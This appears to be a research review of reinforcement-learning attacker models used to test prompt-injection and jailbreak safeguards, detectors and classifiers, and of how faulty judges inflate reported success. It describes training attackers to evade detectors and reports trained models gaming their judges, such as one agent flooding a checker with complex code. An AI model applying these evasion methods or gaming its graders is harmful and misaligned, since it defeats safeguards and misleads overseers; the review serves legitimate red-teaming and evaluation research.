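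They blame two faults in the ordinary update. The first is that the attacker starts writing near-copies of the few attacks that happen to work. Once all the attacks in a group are nearly alike, the attacker stops finding anything new and may get stuck before it has found an approach that works broadly.

The second fault is that much of the training signal comes from failures rather than the rare successes, and failures teach the attacker little about what would work. In the example of 12 attacks, the one success has an advantage of 3.32 and the advantages of the 11 failures add up to −3.32, so half of the signal goes into discouraging wordings that failed.

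PISmith addresses the first fault with a bonus for unpredictable writing, which is largest when success is rare and switches off when the attacks are varied enough. It addresses the second by giving successes extra weight while they are rare. The bonus alone raised the success rate to 57%, but the extra weight alone raised it only to 9%, which makes sense because extra weight can't help if the attacker never finds a success.

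These results show that testers can overestimate a safeguard if they train the attacker with a less effective update. A tester who had used the ordinary update would have reported that Meta-SecAlign-8B stopped about 95% of trained attacks. The target model, the attacker's starting point and the training data were the same in both cases.

Another way to deal with rare success is to include an easier target in training. RL-Hammer, a 2025 attack by Wen and colleagues, trains against an undefended model and a defended one together, so that the attacker succeeds sometimes early on. In the comparison by Yin and colleagues, it averaged 48% on the 13 benchmarks, well behind PISmith. But on InjecAgent, a simpler test in which an agent makes a single decision, the two were practically tied at 98% and 99%, so the modified update is not always necessary.

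Easier practice doesn't always work either. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, describes one case in which RL-Hammer trained for 20 epochs, or passes through its data. It found an injection that made an undefended Llama 3.1 8B transfer money, but it still failed against the defended version. This case doesn't show whether the defence would have held for another 20 epochs.

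A third approach is to reward near misses, as the feedback model in *Learning to Inject* does. The paper's attacker, AutoInject, trains from scratch for each pair of user task and injected goal, and can query the target up to 260 times per pair. The paper measures how much the training and the feedback each contributed on simulated banking tasks, using an easier and a harder target.

| Version of the attacker | GPT-4.1-nano (easier) | GPT-5-nano (harder) |
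|---|---|---|
| Training and feedback | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Training only | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Feedback only | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Neither | 90.5% | 17.4% |

An attacker that never updated its weights still succeeded on about nine in ten pairs against the easier target, because it had many attempts and often needed only one, so training could add little. Against the harder target, training and feedback together doubled the success rate, but neither had much effect alone. This fits the idea that the attacker needs some signal from its failures before weight updates can help.

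Reinforcement learning doesn't always defeat a target completely within such a small budget. Over all 949 pairs in AgentDojo, a public test environment for agents, AutoInject succeeded on 58% against Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 11.5% against GPT-5-nano. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger relative of the model that Yin and colleagues attacked, it succeeded on seven of the 32 hardest pairs (21.9%), while the best fixed attack succeeded on one.

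Mohammedalamen and colleagues directly compared a graded reward with an all-or-nothing one. When Llama Guard or ShieldGemma screened the inputs and outputs, the graded reward did better for every combination of target and safeguard. This would be expected if the safeguards kept most all-or-nothing rewards at zero. The results may not carry over to attackers that write their own text, because this attacker only chooses which kind of rewriting to use.

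Without the safeguards, neither reward was consistently better. The graded reward did slightly better against two Llama models (36.8% to 32.4% for the smaller and 35.2% to 31.4% for the larger). The all-or-nothing reward did clearly better against Qwen3-4B (63.1% to 46.4%) and also did better against a fourth model. Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest that all-or-nothing rewards fail against targets that refuse more often. Their baseline results don't fit this explanation very well, since unmodified harmful prompts succeeded less often against Qwen3-4B (16.3%) than against the larger Llama model (25.0%), though both figures are uncertain.

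A simpler explanation for the Qwen result is that a graded reward can mislead the attacker. The one used there measures how similar an answer is to the reference answer, which can rise without the attack succeeding. When real successes are common enough to learn from, the attacker may do better without the graded reward. AutoInject seems to reflect a similar view, because it reduces the weight of the feedback model as training goes on.

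Giving the attacker five more kinds of rewriting made it perform worse, although it could have ignored them. With more options, it had fewer trials of each within the same budget. Longer episodes, in which the attacker could revise a prompt more times before starting over, helped against the Llama models but hurt against Qwen3-4B. Switching to a quite different learning algorithm had little effect.

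Results on GPT-5-nano suggest that how vulnerable a model appears can depend heavily on how the attacker was trained. Slingshot, which was trained against another model, succeeded in 0.3% of attempts. AutoInject was trained against GPT-5-nano and succeeded on 11.5% of AgentDojo pairs. PISmith was also trained against GPT-5-nano, and its single attempts succeeded 24% of the time on AgentDojo and 95% on InjecAgent. When Yin and colleagues added more varied training tasks, the AgentDojo figure rose to 52%. The comparison is rough because Slingshot talks to the target as a user while the other two hide instructions in data, and the success rates count different things. Still, a model's resistance to attackers trained against other models is weak evidence that it would resist one trained against it.

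### Rounds, queries and hours

Papers on trained attackers measure speed in different ways, when they measure it at all.

| Attacker | Training rounds | Use of the target | Time and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slingshot | 460 | About 118,000 conversations | About 39 hours on four A100 GPUs |
| AutoInject | 5 or 32 per pair, depending on the target | At most 260 queries per pair | About 1.5 hours per pair on one Titan RTX GPU, if it uses every query |
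| Mohammedalamen and colleagues, with safeguards | At most 10,000 steps | Several queries per step, total not stated | Two L40S GPUs, hours not stated |

The figure of 118,000 is the number of rounds multiplied by the 256 conversations in each. A conversation can include up to three attacker messages, so the number of queries may be higher. Yin and colleagues report that PISmith succeeded more often than the search methods they compared it with, and needed fewer total queries to the target.

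AutoInject's 260 queries produce an attack on one pair of tasks, so covering all 949 pairs in AgentDojo could take up to about 247,000 queries. Slingshot's 118,000 conversations produced a single policy that works on tasks it has never seen. *Learning to Inject* also compares AutoInject with RL-Hammer, which was allowed 3,900 queries and 114 training tasks. When the researchers reused the attacks on other models and on tasks from other domains, AutoInject's did better on four of five targets. RL-Hammer's did better on GPT-5-nano, but succeeded there only on tasks close to its training data.

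These methods don't need much compute by the standards of AI research. Slingshot's whole run took 156 GPU-hours, and most of AutoInject's running time is spent waiting for the target to reply.

Whether training is worthwhile depends on how much failed attempts matter to the attacker. On the tasks that it could solve, the untrained attacker in *David vs. Goliath* needed about 51 more attempts per success than Slingshot did. At that rate, Slingshot would need roughly 2,300 successes to save as many attempts as the 118,000 conversations used to train it. Someone who wanted a single success would have done better to keep trying with the untrained model. Training makes more sense if the attacker has to limit failed attempts on the real target, for example because the company bans accounts after repeated refusals, and can practise on a copy or a similar model instead. *David vs. Goliath* warns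 that companies may not be able to rely on spotting the training in their traffic, since it can take place entirely on the attacker's own hardware. The transfer results suggest that this worry is justified for some models but, so far, not for others.

The most useful measure of how fast a safeguard fails would be the number of queries the attacker made before its success rate began to climb. The total number of queries doesn't show this, since a run may continue long after the safeguard has effectively failed. The curves for Slingshot rise quickly early in training, but the paper gives no figure for when the rise begins. Nasr and colleagues plot such a curve for one of their runs, against a detector called Data Sentinel. The total also depends on the attacker's initial success rate. Slingshot's 460 rounds began with tasks on which an untrained model already succeeded at least 6% of the time.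 The same run on tasks with a success rate of one in a million would probably have ended without a single success.

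## How completely a fixed safeguard fails

A safeguard can fail early in a training run and still stop many attacks at the end of it. Slingshot's success rate on unseen tasks rose to 67%, so about a third of attempts still failed. Whether this is a complete failure depends on what the percentage is a share of, which varies across studies of fixed safeguards (those that stay the same while the attacker trains).

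### From 2% to 87%

Suppose that a safeguard stops 98% of attempts, so a single attempt has a 2% chance of success. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.98^n

If each attack independently has a 2% chance of getting past the safeguard, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% for 10 attempts, 51% for 35 and 87% for 100. The developer can truthfully report that the safeguard stops 98% of attacks, even though an attacker who tries 100 times will usually succeed.

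The 87% figure also depends on all goals being equally hard. If the safeguard always failed on two goals out of 100 and never on the other 98, the success rate per attempt would still be 2%, but a hundred attempts at each goal would succeed on only those two. Real safeguards probably fall between these two cases. For example, in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) ran an earlier trained attacker, Jailbreak-R1, against OpenAI's GPT-4o. It succeeded in 9.6% of single attempts and reached 47% of its goals within ten attempts. If the attempts had been independent and the goals equally hard, it would have reached 64%.

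An attacker that learns from its failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because its later attempts are more likely to work than its first. Its chances don't keep improving forever, though. Nasr and colleagues allowed their search procedure 800 queries per scenario, but its success rate mostly levelled off after 100 to 200.

A low success rate per attempt can be falsely reassuring, because attackers may still eventually achieve every goal. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest in which more than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes by trying to plant instructions that an AI agent would follow. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with a defence called MELON, fewer than one in 2,000 submissions succeeded, a rate that rounds to 0.0%, yet contestants beat every challenge in the contest.

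A safeguard can also fail on one goal and hold on the rest. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies describes universal jailbreaks as a way to carry out harmful projects that take many exchanges with the model. If a project needs ten answers and the attacker has an independent 87% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten is 25%. An attacker with a universal jailbreak needs to find only one method.

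The answers also have to be useful. Disguising a request can make them much less accurate, as it did for Claude Opus 4 in tests by Cunningham and colleagues. A judge that checks only whether an answer looks harmful would count a harmful-looking but wrong answer as a full success.

### Reinforcement learning against four defences

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could break each of 12 published defences, not how many resources that would take, so they gave the attacker every reasonable advantage. Before a reinforcement-learning run, the attacker model received the methods section of the paper that proposed the defence. In each session it made five tries at one goal, receiving the target's response and a score after each, and only the best try counted. It had 32 sessions, or 160 tries, for each goal. The success rates are therefore probably closer to the share of goals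 reached within a fixed number of tries than to the share of single tries that work.

The table gives the results for the four defences that faced reinforcement learning.

| Defence | What it does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt, which its developers tuned against known jailbreaks | 98% success on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests |
| Circuit Breakers | Retrains the target to resist jailbreaks | 100% success on HarmBench |
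| StruQ | Retrains the target to ignore instructions in outside data | Success in every case tested |
| Data Sentinel | Uses a second model to detect injections | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task, with the detector bypassed in every case |

The papers behind most of the 12 defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Against RPO, Nasr and colleagues also tried an attack that uses the target's internals. It succeeded 96% of the time, which was no better than learning from answers and scores.

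Data Sentinel uses a second model to check each piece of outside text before the target reads it. The second model is told to repeat a secret word and ignore the text. If it fails to repeat the word, the system concludes that the text contains an injection. A successful attack must therefore let the second model repeat the word and still change what the target does. In the test, the target had either to judge the mood of a text or to say whether it was spam, and the attacker tried to make it do the other task. The target did the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have with no defence. Data Sentinel's developers had trained it with adaptive attacks in mind and reported that it missed almost none of the injections they tried.

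Data Sentinel also seemed to hold for much of the training run. At first it immediately stopped the attacker's simple attempts, which all scored low. Midway through, a few attempts partly worked, and the attacker quickly refined them into one that worked reliably. The attacker's score rose more smoothly against the other three defences, so stopping the training early would have made Data Sentinel look like the strongest of the four.

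Nasr and colleagues checked all the successful attacks by hand, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain the results. The results differ in how much harm they imply. The goal against StruQ was to make the target print a particular word, and against Data Sentinel it was to swap one harmless task for another. Both attacks showed that the attacker could control the target, which is what a prompt injection needs, but neither produced dangerous information. The tests also used different benchmarks, so comparing the percentages doesn't show which defence is stronger.

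Only one of the four defences is a detector, and Data Sentinel's reliance on a secret word makes it unlike an ordinary safety classifier.

### Search and people against four detectors

The study tested four stand-alone detectors against only search and human attackers. Three are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Model Armor, is a proprietary Google product. After each attempt, the search procedure received the detector's verdict and confidence score, which a real attacker might not see.

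With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the target, Nasr and colleagues report attack success rates of 90%, 94% and 90% against three of the detectors, though their summary describes all three as over 90%. Results for other target models and for targets with no detector show how much each detector contributed.

| Detector | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign-70B | Ordinary tasks that Gemini completed |
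|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 75% | 99% | 95% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 81% | 94% | 94% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 56% | 82% | 82% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 61% | 64% | 39% |

PromptGuard barely changed the attacker's success rate, while PIGuard lowered it by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the target. But the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would remain resistant if its developers tuned it to an acceptable rate of false alarms. Protect AI's detector interfered with ordinary work just as much as PIGuard but stopped far fewer attacks.

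The target's own training mattered as much as the choice of detector. With no detector, attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded in 75% of scenarios, close to the rate for Gemini with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget, such as several parallel searches, would also break GPT-5 Mini in most scenarios. They didn't test this, but they may be right, because the results of their searches varied so much between runs.

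Detectors also slowed the attacker. When the search succeeded against Gemini, it typically needed 13 queries with no detector and 46 with PIGuard. That difference is too small to stop an automated attack unless the operator acts on the first few alarms.

People as a group did better than the search. Both had attempted 29 scenarios, which covered several kinds of defence as well as the detectors. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one contestant succeeded in each. This compares a single search run with up to about 500 people per scenario. Three contestants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. The contestants' combined 100% success rate therefore reflects many people making many attempts, much like the 87% above.

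### RL-Hammer

RL-Hammer provides more direct evidence about trained attackers and detectors. Wen and colleagues trained separate attackers for different targets and tested the attackers' prompt injections on 100 InjecAgent cases, so the rates have a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points. They counted an attack as a success if the agent took the attacker's action with the right details.

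The table's second column gives the attacker model's success rate before training, and the third gives its success rate after training against that target. The last column gives the highest success rate of any attacker trained only against other models.

| Target | Before training | Trained on this target | Best attacker trained on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 98% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 72% | 1% |
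| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 92% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 92% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 83% | 36% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0% | 77% | 38% |

Wen and colleagues write that RL-Hammer succeeded at least 80% of the time against every target, but their figures for GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet are a little lower. Even so, the trained attacker beat each of the six models in most cases, whereas tests with an untrained attacker would have made them look nearly immune to these injections.

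In the most striking case, GPT-5, none of the attackers trained on other models succeeded more than once in 100 cases, but the attacker that practised on GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini succeeded in 72. This strongly supports the earlier point that resistance to attackers trained on other models is weak evidence of robustness. It also means GPT-5's weaknesses were of little use to an attacker who couldn't practise on it. Practice takes many queries, and Wen and colleagues note that a provider might detect them and ban the attacker.

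InjecAgent is close to a worst case, because the agent has only two tools, one for the user's task and one for the attacker's. On AgentDojo, where the agent can choose among all the tools in a simulated workplace, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Safeguards don't account for all of the failures, and an attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent would carry out the same instructions for a user. When Wen and colleagues gave the instructions openly, as if they came from the user, GPT-4o carried out only 63% of them and Claude only 40%. The attacker therefore achieved about four-fifths of what was possible with GPT-4o and about two-thirds with Claude.

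RL-Hammer also works for jailbreaks. On a standard set of harmful requests, it succeeded 99% of the time against GPT-4o and 97% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a classifier that judged the answers.

Wen and colleagues then tested the injections on four detectors. One is a filter that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, which works mainly against gibberish. Two are small classifiers, Meta's Prompt Guard and Protect AI's detector, which Nasr and colleagues also tested. The fourth is GPT-4o-mini with instructions to look for injections. The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught. The attacker in the last column was also rewarded for fooling GPT-4o-mini.

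| Detector | Plain instruction | Fixed attack template | RL-Hammer | RL-Hammer, also rewarded for evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable-text filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| Protect AI | 23% | 98% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31% | 100% | 85% | 0% |
| *Attack success rate* | *31%* | *46%* | *100%* | *97%* |

Prompt Guard and Protect AI's detector caught nearly every attack that used a familiar template but missed more than four-fifths of RL-Hammer's attacks. RL-Hammer had been rewarded only for succeeding against the target model, not for avoiding detection, and its attacks happened not to resemble those the detectors had learned to recognise. GPT-4o-mini, also used as a detector, caught many more of the attacks until RL-Hammer was rewarded for evading it too. After that, none of the four detectors caught any attacks, although only GPT-4o-mini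 had been used in training, and the attacks' effectiveness fell by just three points.

This is the clearest case here of a detector becoming useless once an attacker is rewarded for evading it. However, Wen and colleagues don't report thresholds or false-alarm rates for any of the four detectors. Prompt Guard's 16% might reflect a high threshold, since it barely disturbed ordinary tasks in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, and a lower threshold might have caught more. There is probably less room to lower the threshold of Protect AI's detector, because it already disrupted so much ordinary work. It would also help to know whether the final attacker's attempts scored just below the detectors' thresholds or close to zero.

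The instructions for GPT-4o-mini also made the attacker's job easier. They described the text as a user's prompt and classed reasonable requests as safe, even if phrased as commands. Under these instructions, "safe" may have been the correct answer for some of the attacks. But the agent received the text through a tool, and a command in a tool's output that the user never gave is suspicious however reasonable it sounds. A detector that was told where the text came from might do better, though it would have to avoid flagging every document that contains instructions.

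The target in this experiment was probably not one of the stronger models, since the attack success rates match those for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with no special defence against injections. A plain, undisguised instruction also got past the detectors most of the time, but the target followed it at most 31% of the time. The difficult part is writing text that both evades the detector and gets a resistant target to comply. RL-Hammer evaded detectors when attacking a weak target and succeeded against GPT-5 when there was no detector, but these results don't show how often it could do both at once.

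### Goals outside the training set

A high success rate on unseen test cases doesn't always mean the attacker can handle new goals. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* describes the InjecAgent split that comes with RL-Hammer's code. It combines 17 user tasks with 30 attacker instructions to make 510 cases and randomly assigns 310 of them to training, so each attacker instruction appears in training about ten times. RL-Hammer's results show that it can get familiar instructions past a target in new pairings with user tasks, but not that it would succeed with an instruction it had never practised.

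Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues tested this more directly in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026). They took two sets of goals from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models, then trained an attacker on one set and tested it on the other. They chose test goals that ordinary content-safety data rarely covers. The attacker received a plain-language description of the goal, with a specific example and a suggested way to disguise the request. The targets were two fairly small open models with no separate safety classifier, so the results concern the models' own safety training.

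The attacker succeeded 85% of the time on the goals it had trained on, up from 34% before training. On the unseen goals, it succeeded 29% of the time, up from 21%, and a version trained against a different target succeeded 38% of the time. Training therefore raised the success rate by 51 percentage points on the training goals, but by only 8 to 17 points on the unseen ones.

The 85% and the 29% are not directly comparable because a language model judged success on the familiar goals, while garak's own detectors, which mostly look for fixed patterns, judged the unseen ones. It is safer to compare each figure with the untrained model's result under the same scoring. Even then, the average for unseen goals may understate the attacker's ability. On some of those goals, the trained and untrained attackers both scored zero because an automatic step had rewritten the goal so heavily that the detector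 was no longer checking for what the attacker was pursuing, so those zeros don't measure the targets' safeguards.

However, the training curves suggest that the attacker did specialise. Its success on the training goals was highest after three passes through the data, while its success on some unseen goals peaked earlier. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the attacker may begin to overfit to the training goals after the first pass. If so, a longer run could make a safeguard appear to fail more completely on those goals while making the attacker less successful on others.

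This should give developers little reassurance, since an attacker usually knows what they want and can train a model for that goal. The results matter more for testing, because a single general-purpose attacker model will probably miss weaknesses that one trained for a particular goal would find.

### SR-Agent

SR-Agent, the defended model in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, shows the clearest published resistance to RL-Hammer. The paper collects an agent's actions on tasks that contain injections, including actions that follow the injected instruction. It has a stronger model explain why the correct action is better, then trains the agent on those explanations. The resulting agent reasons about injections before it acts and has no separate classifier.

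The developers trained two new RL-Hammer attackers against each target and averaged the results.

| Target | Success rate at the end of training | Highest rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no defence | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| SR-Agent, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, no defence | 59.5% | 68.0% |
| SR-Agent, based on Qwen3-8B | 17.0% | 21.5% |

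These results call for caution because SR-Agent's developers tested it themselves, used only 100 cases, and trained each attacker for only 20 passes through the data. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, their attacker reached a 69.5% success rate, which was at its highest when training ended. Wen and colleagues trained for 40 passes and reached 98% against the same model. The shorter test clearly understated that model's vulnerability, and it may have understated SR-Agent's too. A more effective training method, such as PISmith, might also produce a stronger attacker.

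On the other hand, the attack rate against the Llama version of SR-Agent peaked at the 13th pass and then fell, so it wasn't heading towards 98% when the run stopped. The developers also trained a version of the Qwen model on explanations that left out the comparison between correct and incorrect actions. The same attack procedure reached 65% against that version, about as high as against the undefended model. Since the attacker could beat a similar model that had most of the same training, the resistance is more likely to be real, at least against this attacker.

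SR-Agent's result would be notable if it holds up, because Nasr and colleagues argue that training a model on a fixed set of attacks fails against adaptive attackers, and SR-Agent's training attacks came from a fixed collection of templates. Any loss of performance on ordinary work also seems moderate. On AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, the Qwen version completed 52%, down from 61%, and the Llama version improved from 28% to 37%.

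Even so, 17.5% per attempt is a high rate for an agent with access to someone's bank account. If attempts are independent, ten of them would give the attacker about an 85% chance of at least one success. That figure wouldn't hold if the same 17 or 18 cases failed every time. Repeating the attacks on each case would be an easy way to check.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers are a better test of how completely a strong safety classifier fails, but the published evidence comes from different kinds of attack. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the first generation reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The classifiers stopped a similar proportion in the sample of human attacks that Sharma and colleagues used, although a much smaller share of those attacks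 worked without the classifiers.

The remaining successes behind the 4.4% average could be scattered or share a common method. Anthropic considers universal jailbreaks the greatest risk and writes that the first generation came close to preventing them.

In February 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, described an automated attack that develops universal jailbreaks based only on whether the system blocks each input. The institute believes this is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. An automated attack need not involve a model trained by reinforcement learning, so this is not direct evidence about trained attackers. But it shows that hiding the classifier's scores and internals is not enough to stop an automated attack. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can also learn from whether its inputs are blocked, provided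 some get through.

Cunningham and colleagues based their analysis of the newer classifiers' robustness on human attackers. UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI also attacked versions of the system. The low rate of serious vulnerabilities in that work is good evidence that the classifiers resist skilled people working by hand, but weaker evidence that they would resist an attacker that can practise on them for hundreds of thousands of queries. GPT-5 also looked almost unbreakable until an attacker trained against it. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5 had no separate classifier in that test and the attacker was attempting prompt injections.

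UK AISI reports that it has jailbroken every model it has tested, and that some safeguards now take more time, effort and expertise to break.

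## Successes that exist only in the score

An attacker model's success rate is only as reliable as the judge that scores its attempts. Training reinforces whatever the judge counts as a success, so the attacker may learn to break the safeguard, fool the judge, or both, and its score rises either way. Counting false successes makes the safeguard look weaker than it is.

The training record alone isn't enough to determine whether all of an attacker's wins were real. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that a run with only real wins and a run with some false ones can leave exactly the same record of outputs and verdicts. Detecting false wins therefore requires information from outside the run.

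### Three causes

In some runs the attacker learns to exploit the judge. An attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained against StruQ scored well by repeating a string many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. The same thing happens in ordinary training. *Gaia2* (2026), a paper on a test environment for agents, describes an agent that learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model checking its work and led it to approve wrong results. Adding a check on the style of the messages stopped this.

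A judge can also make mistakes that the attacker has not learned to cause. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a testing tool that reported many jailbreaks, but most were refusals that the scorer had counted because they quoted the harmful phrase.

The third cause is a fault in the test system. If a filter crashes and the system then lets everything through, every attack seems to beat the filter. Liu and colleagues give no reward when the target's reply is empty or the judge's verdict is unreadable, and they leave those attempts out of training. These rules wouldn't catch a crashed filter, because the target still replies and the judge still returns a verdict. A tester could catch the crash by including in every batch a request that the filter normally blocks.

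A crashed filter inflates the score for as long as it is down, whatever the attacker writes. If all the attacks in a group succeed because the filter is down, the attacker learns nothing from them. Mistakes that the attacker can trigger become more common as training goes on, while other mistakes add a fairly steady number of false wins.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards and finds that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors a model can learn to trigger may ruin it. In one experiment it describes, the checker for an arithmetic task wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The trained model got 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

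### The bank's guardrails

Liu and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia study an attacker trained against guardrails for a financial-services application. The guardrails check users' requests and the model's replies against set policies. When the researchers reviewed early results by hand, they found that the reward could overstate the number of confirmed bypasses.

One of their targets is the personal-data detector described earlier, where an attack earns no reward unless it contains a given value. Checking for the value is difficult because an exact text match rejects legitimate disguises, such as a name written in unusual Unicode letters, along with invalid changes, such as a phone number with one digit altered.

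They therefore compared more flexible checkers on 800 examples written by the attacker and 1,200 adapted from a public collection. The checkers included Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic; Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text; and one that used GLM-OCR to read the text as an image and then looked for a match. The table shows how often each checker missed a value that was present and how often it reported one that was absent.

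| Checker | Missed, attacker's examples | Wrongly found, attacker's examples | Missed, public examples | Wrongly found, public examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier language-model check | 11.0% | 13.5% | not tested | not tested |
| GLM-OCR and matching | 19.0% | 5.0% | 8.3% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Jev | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

When a check finds a value that isn't there, it counts an invalid attack as a success. The earlier check would have accepted about one in seven invalid attacks. When a check misses a value, the attacker loses credit for a disguise that worked. Jev beat Opus by a handful of cases, which may be chance, but Jev typically took 0.18 seconds per check, compared with 3.6 for Opus.

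### Credit for breaking the wrong policy

For conversations, Opus 4.8 scores how well the target's reply complied with the policy under test, and a score below 0.25 counts as a break. A reply can be bad without breaking that policy. In an invented example from the paper, the attacker is supposed to get a chocolate-cake recipe, but the target reveals someone's email address and phone number and gives no recipe. The bank would want to know about the leak, but the attacker didn't achieve its assigned goal.

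The scoring rules already required the judge, Opus, to disregard unrelated failures, but it still credited some. Liu and colleagues searched for credited breaks whose written explanations suggested a mismatch and found 274. One of the researchers reviewed them and found that none of the attacks had achieved its goal. Because the team searched specifically for this error, the result shows that it occurs but not how often. The count also depends on a single reviewer.

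Next, they compared other judges with Opus on recorded exchanges from the same collection of about 60,500. The table shows Laya, the small model mentioned earlier, before and after training on Opus's labels. CLM-8B is another model that chooses among fixed answers. AUC is the chance that a judge ranks a random break above a random non-break, so guessing would score 0.5. The last two columns are calculated as if Opus's labels were correct.

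| Judge | AUC | Agreement with Opus | Share of its breaks that Opus also credited | Share of Opus's breaks that it found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.974 | 80.3% | 98.9% | 66.5% |
| Laya, before training | 0.596 | 52.7% | 26.3% | 66.5% |
| Laya, after training | 0.971 | 92.3% | 80.7% | 84.0% |
| CLM-8B | 0.746 | 69.3% | 66.8% | 90.0% |

The figures imply that the trained Laya and Jev judged different mixes of cases, which makes Laya's agreement with Opus look much higher than Jev's. Opus must have counted about 57% of Jev's cases as breaks, compared with about 21% of Laya's. Jev seldom counts a case as a break when Opus doesn't, but it misses a third of the breaks Opus counts, so its agreement falls when more of the cases are breaks. With Laya's mix and the same error rates, Jev would also agree with Opus about 92% of the time.

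A perfect copy of Opus would credit all 274 false wins, so agreement with Opus is a poor goal when Opus makes mistakes. Jev rejected 223 of the false wins (81.4%) but only about a third of all the breaks Opus credited, so it wasn't simply rejecting most breaks. Liu and colleagues don't report this test for Laya or CLM-8B.

The study's main limit is that it did not include retraining an attacker with any of the alternative judges. The recorded attacks didn't come from an attacker trained on Jev's scores. Such an attacker might learn to trigger Jev's mistakes, so Jev's 81.4% could fall once its scores set the reward.

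In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained models on Jev's scores, but to produce harmless answers rather than attacks. On a labelled test set, Jev confidently rated 30 of 267 harmful responses as safe and confidently flagged no harmless ones. A model trained to look safe could exploit such errors. An attacker would instead miss rewards for real successes, so Jev might make a safeguard look stronger than it is. That would fit its results at the bank, where it credited few breaks that Opus hadn't.

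The form of the reward also mattered. When the reward followed Jev's probability, the amount of harm Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 runs, according to a second classifier. When the reward was yes or no, that amount rose in both runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points.

### How 10% becomes 14.5%

Suppose that 10% of attacks truly succeed and that the judge recognises all of these but also credits 5% of the failures. The apparent success rate is

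0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145

or 14.5%. The false wins are 0.045 of all attempts, which is about 31% of the apparent successes.

The best automated judges currently have an error rate of about 5%. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six common judges against human labels on two sets of responses. The most accurate judge counted 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes in one set and 3.9% in the other. Scorers that only look for typical phrases do far worse. *Agentic Security* estimates that they catch about 90% of real successes but also count about 30% of failures as successes. At those rates, the same attacks would appear to succeed 36% of the time, and three-quarters of those apparent successes would be false.

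The judge's errors do the most damage when the safeguard is strong, because there are more failed attacks that the judge can mistake for successes. The table uses a fixed error rate of 5% for the judge.

| True success rate | Apparent success rate | Share of successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 31% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 98% |

Repeated attempts magnify the effect of the judge's errors. Suppose a safeguard never fails, but the judge mistakenly counts each failed attempt as a success with an independent probability of 5%. An attacker that tries 100 times then has a 99.4% chance of at least one apparent success. A report that counts goals reached within 100 attempts would show the safeguard failing on nearly every goal.

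*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) includes a comparison in which the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction for the judge's errors. That attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. For the same study, people labeled 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they found only 1,437 (22%) of them harmful, although the paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the other way round. The 22% figure doesn't apply to red-teaming in general, partly because methods that make so many attempts collect many of the judge's errors.

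### How training raises the false share

The calculation so far treats the judge's error rate as fixed, but training can raise it. Suppose the attacker doubles its true success rate to 20% and also learns a writing style that gets the judge to count half of its failures as successes. The apparent rate is then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50, or 60%, and two-thirds of the apparent successes are false. Someone watching the score would conclude that the attacker had become four times as successful.

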